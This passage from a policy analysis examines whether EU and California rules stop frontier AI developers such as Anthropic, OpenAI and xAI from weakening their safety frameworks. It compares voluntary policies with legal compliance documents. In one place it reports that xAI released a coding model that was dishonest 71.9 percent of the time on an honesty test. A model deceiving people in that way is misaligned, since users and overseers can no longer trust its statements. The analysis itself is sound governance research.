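The AI Office would therefore probably win against a company whose main excuse was its rivals' conduct. That isn't certain, because signatories write their own acceptance criteria and the Code doesn't require them to ignore competitors.

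### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's clause lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under Measure 4.1, a framework must justify how its criteria ensure that risks are acceptable. This is hard to do for criteria that may loosen just when the world has become more dangerous. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the other developer, but its safeguards could still be inadequate if that developer is reckless.

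In OpenAI's favour, the Code allows a signatory to revise its framework at any time. In its clause, OpenAI only gives advance notice of a power it would have anyway and sets conditions on using it. Any adjusted framework would itself have to comply with the Code.

It is arguable whether the EU rules would have blocked this change. They would probably allow the clause itself, since having it in a framework harms nobody. Using it is riskier. If OpenAI released a model that it would have held back if not for the rival, the AI Office could argue that the risk had been unacceptable all along. OpenAI's position would be stronger if the rival had published its weights.

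### Anthropic's removal of the pause commitment

Measure 13.1 of the second draft would have required a framework to set out the conditions in which the company would not develop or deploy a model. The final Code has no separate requirement of this kind. It requires a framework to contain the acceptance criteria and explain how the company uses them, and Measure 4.2 binds signatories whether or not their frameworks repeat it. Deleting a promise to pause would therefore not in itself breach the Code.

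Anthropic's replacement is harder to judge. Under version 3.0, the company explains in a Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic can use the report to signal that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high, and still go ahead. They also think the reports contain broadly the information the EU expects in a Model Report.

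Anthropic could not safely state the same conclusion in both documents. If it told the AI Office that its own model posed an unacceptable risk and released it anyway, it would clearly breach Measure 4.2. To stay within the Code, it would have to say that the industry's risk was unacceptable but that its own contribution was acceptable. This is the marginal-risk argument again, so it is also arguable whether the Code would have blocked this change.

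The rule may therefore discourage candour. A company is in breach if it admits its model is too dangerous but believes that stopping would make matters worse. Another company in the same position could define acceptable risk as risk no greater than its competitors', and could then at least argue that it complies. Williams and Freund saw a similar temptation in Anthropic's old escape clause. A regulator that wants honest reports would need to explicitly reject that definition of acceptable risk.

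### The six verdicts

| Change | Main measure | Verdict | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removes persuasion | 2.1 and 4.1 | Forbidden | Every signatory must have tiers for harmful manipulation |
| OpenAI may adjust to rivals | 4.1 and 4.2 | Arguable | The Code does not settle whether marginal risk is enough |
| Anthropic narrows its insider standard | 6.1 | Arguable, probably a breach | The goal must cover insiders, but the Code sets no level |
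| Anthropic drops its pause commitment | 4.2 | Arguable | The company may not proceed at unacceptable risk, but it defines "acceptable" |
| Anthropic drops escalating safety levels | 4.1 | Allowed | One unreached tier is enough |
| Anthropic makes security against states an industry recommendation | 6.1 | Allowed for now | States count only if the company expects them to attack |

The Code constrains developers most where it names something a framework must contain. Under the Code, OpenAI could not have left manipulation out of its framework, because the Code lists it. Where the Code names a subject but sets no level, as with insiders, the AI Office has to argue from the measure's purpose. The Code gives the least guidance on promises about models that don't exist yet, which were the promises Anthropic found hardest to keep.

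None of the six verdicts depends on what the earlier version contained. Anthropic's May 2025 policy made no commitments on manipulation, so as a Code framework it would have failed on the same ground as OpenAI's, even though Anthropic had never had such a commitment to weaken. Conversely, a company that plans two levels ahead can cut back to one and be in the same position as a rival that only ever planned one level ahead.

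## Legal compliance documents kept separate from voluntary policies

Supporters of the EU rules assume (premise 4) that the document the law requires governs what a company does. But Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a compliance document alongside their voluntary framework, and the voluntary framework mostly takes precedence. The compliance documents cover risks that the voluntary ones leave out, but contain little about what the company would do if a model posed those risks.

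### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, two weeks before California's SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how the company would comply.

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the new document would serve SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy would reflect what the company thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. Version 3.0 of the policy leaves further legal requirements to separate documents. In a footnote, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions to its compliance documents. California's definition starts at about 50 casualties or $1 billion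 in damage from a single incident, far below the existential threats that version 3.0 gives as examples.

Critics think the compliance document promises too little. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher calls it "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy because it defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

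| | Responsible Scaling Policy since version 3.0 | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | All four of the Code's specified risks |
| Thresholds | Descriptions of what a model can do | Two described tiers for each risk |
| Safeguards | At least ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons; mostly goals beyond that | A general approach, with nothing binding attached to the tiers, according to Gallagher |
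| Stopping | A duty to delay in two situations | The Code's Measure 4.2 applies, whatever the document contains |
| Amendment | A marked-up comparison for most revisions | A changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update |

A promise can change when it moves from the voluntary policy to the compliance document. In version 2.2 of the voluntary policy, Anthropic expected its security programme to include independent checks of its risk assessments, audits of a sample of its controls, and regular attacks by "industry-renowned" testers. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, found that version 3.0 no longer contains this passage. The nearest equivalent is in the compliance document, where Anthropic writes that it has its security controls "regularly tested and independently reviewed". This is vaguer, but California can seek a penalty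 if Anthropic doesn't do it. Anthropic did not mention the move when it announced version 3.0.

### Did the compliance document change after February 2026?

Anthropic's rewrite of its voluntary policy on 24 February 2026 is the best available test of whether EU law stops a developer from weakening its framework. Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause even though it had signed the Code and was already subject to Article 55. The test is imperfect because the Commission could not enforce the duties until August.

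Anthropic revised its compliance document six days later and twice more by the end of July. The dates and descriptions in the right-hand column come from the document's changelog, which Zhu reprints.

| Date | Voluntary policy | Compliance document |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | | Version 1 |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0: general pause promise ends, research threshold redefined | |
| 2 March 2026 | | 1.1: tiers revised for all four risks; first tiers for manipulation |
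| 2 April 2026 | 3.1: research threshold clarified | |
| 26 May 2026 | 3.3: threshold for new chemical and biological weapons rewritten | |
| 8 June 2026 | | 1.2: research and weapons thresholds revised |
| 8 July 2026 | 3.4: research threshold revised again | |
| 24 July 2026 | | 2: research threshold revised to match version 3.4 |

The two documents moved in opposite directions on which risks they cover. As Williams and Freund noted, Anthropic had just removed radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyber operations from its voluntary policy. The compliance document continued to cover these risks and gained tiers for harmful manipulation, which the voluntary policy doesn't cover. The Code's fixed list of risks probably explains the difference. But Anthropic didn't add the manipulation tiers until ten weeks after it first published the document, although the Code had required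 them from the start.

In the March changelog entry, Anthropic was less specific about the other tiers. It wrote that it had revised them to fit its "evolving threat models and capability assessments", which could mean it made them stricter or looser.

In June and July the compliance document clearly followed the voluntary policy. In June, Anthropic revised the compliance document 13 days after rewriting the weapons threshold in the voluntary policy. In July the gap was 16 days, and Anthropic said it was aligning the document with the voluntary policy. If Anthropic also carried over April's clarification of the research threshold, which made that threshold harder to reach, then it loosened the document that was supposed to provide a stable baseline to match the voluntary policy.

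Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions from the portal where it publishes the document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warned that without changelogs, observers would struggle to distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening. Here they have a changelog but not the withdrawn texts. The AI Office could compare the versions if Anthropic sent it the same texts, though Anthropic may have given the Office a longer Code framework than the one it published.

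#### Would a single document have made a difference?

There is no sign that the promise to pause was ever in the compliance document. If Gallagher's description is right, Anthropic could drop the promise without changing that document. In December, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not abandon such commitments "quietly". It then dropped the promise openly, but SB 53 did not require it to announce the change because the law did not cover the document that contained the promise.

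Gallagher objects that Anthropic could have submitted the Responsible Scaling Policy itself for legal compliance. But Anthropic could still have issued version 3.0. California would have required the new text and a justification within 30 days, and Anthropic published both the same day. The AI Office would have received a changelog and could have asked whether the new version was still state of the art.

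Keeping the documents separate therefore made little difference to the February rewrite. The separation matters more when a company breaks a commitment without first revising it. If the voluntary policy had been the legal framework, California could have penalised Anthropic for ignoring any commitment in it.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, serves two legal purposes. It is the framework that California requires and the public summary of OpenAI's Code framework, which is not public.

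OpenAI designed the summary to meet "the baseline legal requirements" of several laws. The Preparedness Framework contains its own approach to managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. When OpenAI announced the summary, it described it as applying "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations, so the legal document derives from the voluntary one.

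*From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how OpenAI reaches a decision under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI first reports what a model can do and then whether the safeguards reduce the danger enough. A model with Critical capability needs adequate safeguards during development as well as before release. The company's leaders may accept the remaining risk.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
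|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | All four of the Code's specified risks |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Thresholds | High and Critical | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation |
| Safeguards | Required before release at High, and during development at Critical | Suited to the model's capabilities, with no list for each tier |
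| Stopping | Leaders decide; requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system | No deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Amendment | OpenAI's own process, with a changelog in version 2 | Changelog and justification within 30 days; two board-level bodies see material updates |

OpenAI's legal compliance document is stricter in some respects than its voluntary Preparedness Framework. It covers much smaller disasters and, unlike the framework, has no clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements because of a rival. If OpenAI used the framework's clause to release a model, it could comply with the framework and still violate the legal document. But OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable, so it might avoid the conflict by finding that the remaining risk was low enough.

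Other parts of the legal document are vague. OpenAI writes that it "may" consult outside experts, including independent evaluators, whereas the Code requires outside evaluation with only two exceptions. OpenAI calls its tiers for loss of control exploratory, except those on AI self-improvement. The document lists nuclear and radiological weapons among the specified risks, but its two higher tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI says it can't fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

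The division of responsibility is also a problem for premise 4. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider under EU law, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. But the legal document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides whether to deploy a model. The AI Office therefore has good reason to read the voluntary framework too.

#### Harmful manipulation returns without a tier

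OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion risks in April 2025. A year later, its legal compliance document listed manipulation as a systemic risk and gave influence operations and election interference as examples.

The section on risk tiers has a heading for manipulation but lists no tiers under it. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess the risk. It estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three specified risks, although the Code requires both the estimate and the tiers for all four.

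OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on networks of accounts and on what users do with a model's output. Monitoring is less useful for deciding whether to release the model.

The public document is only a summary, so the full Code framework might contain tiers that OpenAI left out. That would be hard to reconcile with its statement that it is still developing a way to assess the risk. If the full text has no tiers either, OpenAI is in breach of the Code. So far the EU rules seem to have led OpenAI to list the risk again, but not to set a threshold that would affect a release.

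### Developers with one public framework

Zhu lists separate compliance documents for only two of the 12 developers that have published safety frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI. The others may have unpublished ones. Amazon, for example, has signed the Code, but its public framework dates from February 2025, five months before the Code appeared. If Amazon has to send the AI Office a framework, it has either sent a different document or relied on one it wrote before the requirements existed.

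Google DeepMind still publishes only its Frontier Safety Framework, which it revised again in April 2026. Zhu counted 10 commitments that the revision strengthened, 6 that it weakened and 11 that it added. The company's changelog fully identified 8 of the strengthened commitments and none of the weakened ones.

Microsoft used to promise that, every six months, it would discuss how its framework might need to improve. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, which is also the minimum under the Code. Its changelog describes the change as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The Code allows more frequent reviews, but Microsoft treated the legal minimum as a reason to review its framework less often.

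xAI renamed its policy a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. It had previously promised to deploy a system only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that one week after setting this limit, xAI released a coding model that was dishonest 71.9 percent of the time. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In June 2026 it replaced the number with a promise to apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of safety. These terms closely resemble the Code's, but outsiders can no longer use a published score to check whether xAI has kept its promise.

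Meta hasn't signed the Code, so the changes to its safety framework show little about the effect of the EU rules. In April 2026 it replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as its rule for models that reach its high-risk threshold. It now requires strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack and reduce the risk to a moderate level. Zhu counted 57 new commitments in the same revision.

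Across the seven developers that have revised their frameworks, Zhu found no sign that companies explained their changes better once SB 53 applied. Their own accounts failed to fully identify 60 percent of important changes before 2026 and 67 percent afterwards. The share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell from 78 to 72 percent. Zhu compared too few revisions to show what effect the law had. The study also relied heavily on Claude models to classify the changes, and no other person classified them independently.

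### Does the law provide a baseline or encourage minimal promises?

The appeal of Anthropic's division of labour is that the law maintains a baseline while the company can experiment above it without risking a penalty each time it changes its mind. Anthropic has used this freedom. In March 2026 it completed a voluntary goal to study how longer or better data retention might improve its safeguards. It had promised to say within six weeks whether it would set a further goal, and in May it announced that it would not, though it was undertaking a major project on the same subject. If every such goal had been a legal duty, the company would probably have published fewer of them.

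The EU rules did act as a baseline for which risks companies cover. Anthropic's compliance document still covered nuclear weapons and cyberattacks after its voluntary policy stopped doing so, and OpenAI's compliance document covers manipulation. The evidence for a baseline is weaker on thresholds, because Anthropic kept revising its compliance document to match its voluntary policy.

Gallagher sees the separation as a way to avoid being bound. In Gallagher's view, Anthropic keeps its detailed commitments in a policy with no legal force and puts vague, discretionary ones in its compliance document, which has legal force. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed the compliance document, because its commitments are easy to meet. Gallagher expects other companies to copy this approach, since Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety.

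A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model shows why a company might prefer vague wording in its legal documents. OpenAI released the model in February 2026 as its first with High capability in cybersecurity. Critics said the company's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act on their own over long periods. Unclear wording in a voluntary framework brings criticism, but in a legal compliance document it could also lead to a case brought by California's Attorney General.

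The possible penalty is small, however. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 records that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion, so the company would earn $1 million in about half an hour. Companies that write cautious legal documents are probably worried about investigations, publicity and private lawsuits as well as the fine.

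#### When a modest binding promise is worth more

A modest promise with legal force can protect the public better than an ambitious one that the company can revoke. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company would protect its models at level 2 out of 10 if it had made no promise, and would fall back to that level if it broke one. Once keeping the promise becomes expensive, a voluntary promise of level 8 has a 40 percent chance of being kept, and a binding promise of level 5 has a 90 percent chance. The average level of protection is then 4.7 with the binding promise and 4.4 with the voluntary one.

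| Promises | Average protection |
|---|---|
| Voluntary promise of 8 only | 4.4 |
| Binding promise of 5 only | 4.7 |
| Both | 6.0 |
| Voluntary promise of 8 and binding promise of 2 | 4.4 |

The company does best with both promises, because the binding one limits the damage when the voluntary one fails. Even if publishing two documents made the voluntary promise worthless, the average would fall only to 4.7, still higher than with the voluntary promise alone. This is a good answer to the objection that keeping the documents separate weakens the voluntary policy.

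This doesn't answer the complaint about minimal legal promises. In the last row, the company legally commits only to what it would have done anyway, so the legal document adds nothing. Judging by the public documents, companies seem closer to this position on thresholds and safeguards than on the list of risks. The full Code frameworks may contain more, and the duties in Article 55 apply however little a company writes down.

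Anthropic can reply that it has asked for stronger law. In June 2026, it proposed that the largest developers be required to test their models for catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them and publish the results (Anthropic, 2026). A government agency would oversee them and have the authority to act on what it found. The proposal is evidence that Anthropic does not want the weakest possible rules for the industry. It suggests only one reason why Anthropic promises so little in its own compliance document, which is that a duty shared with its rivals would put the company at less of a disadvantage than one it took on alone.

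The AI Office could use the voluntary frameworks to press for better legal ones. If a company publicly describes a safeguard as best practice but leaves it out of its Code framework, the Office can ask why. But companies might respond by promising less in their voluntary frameworks as well.
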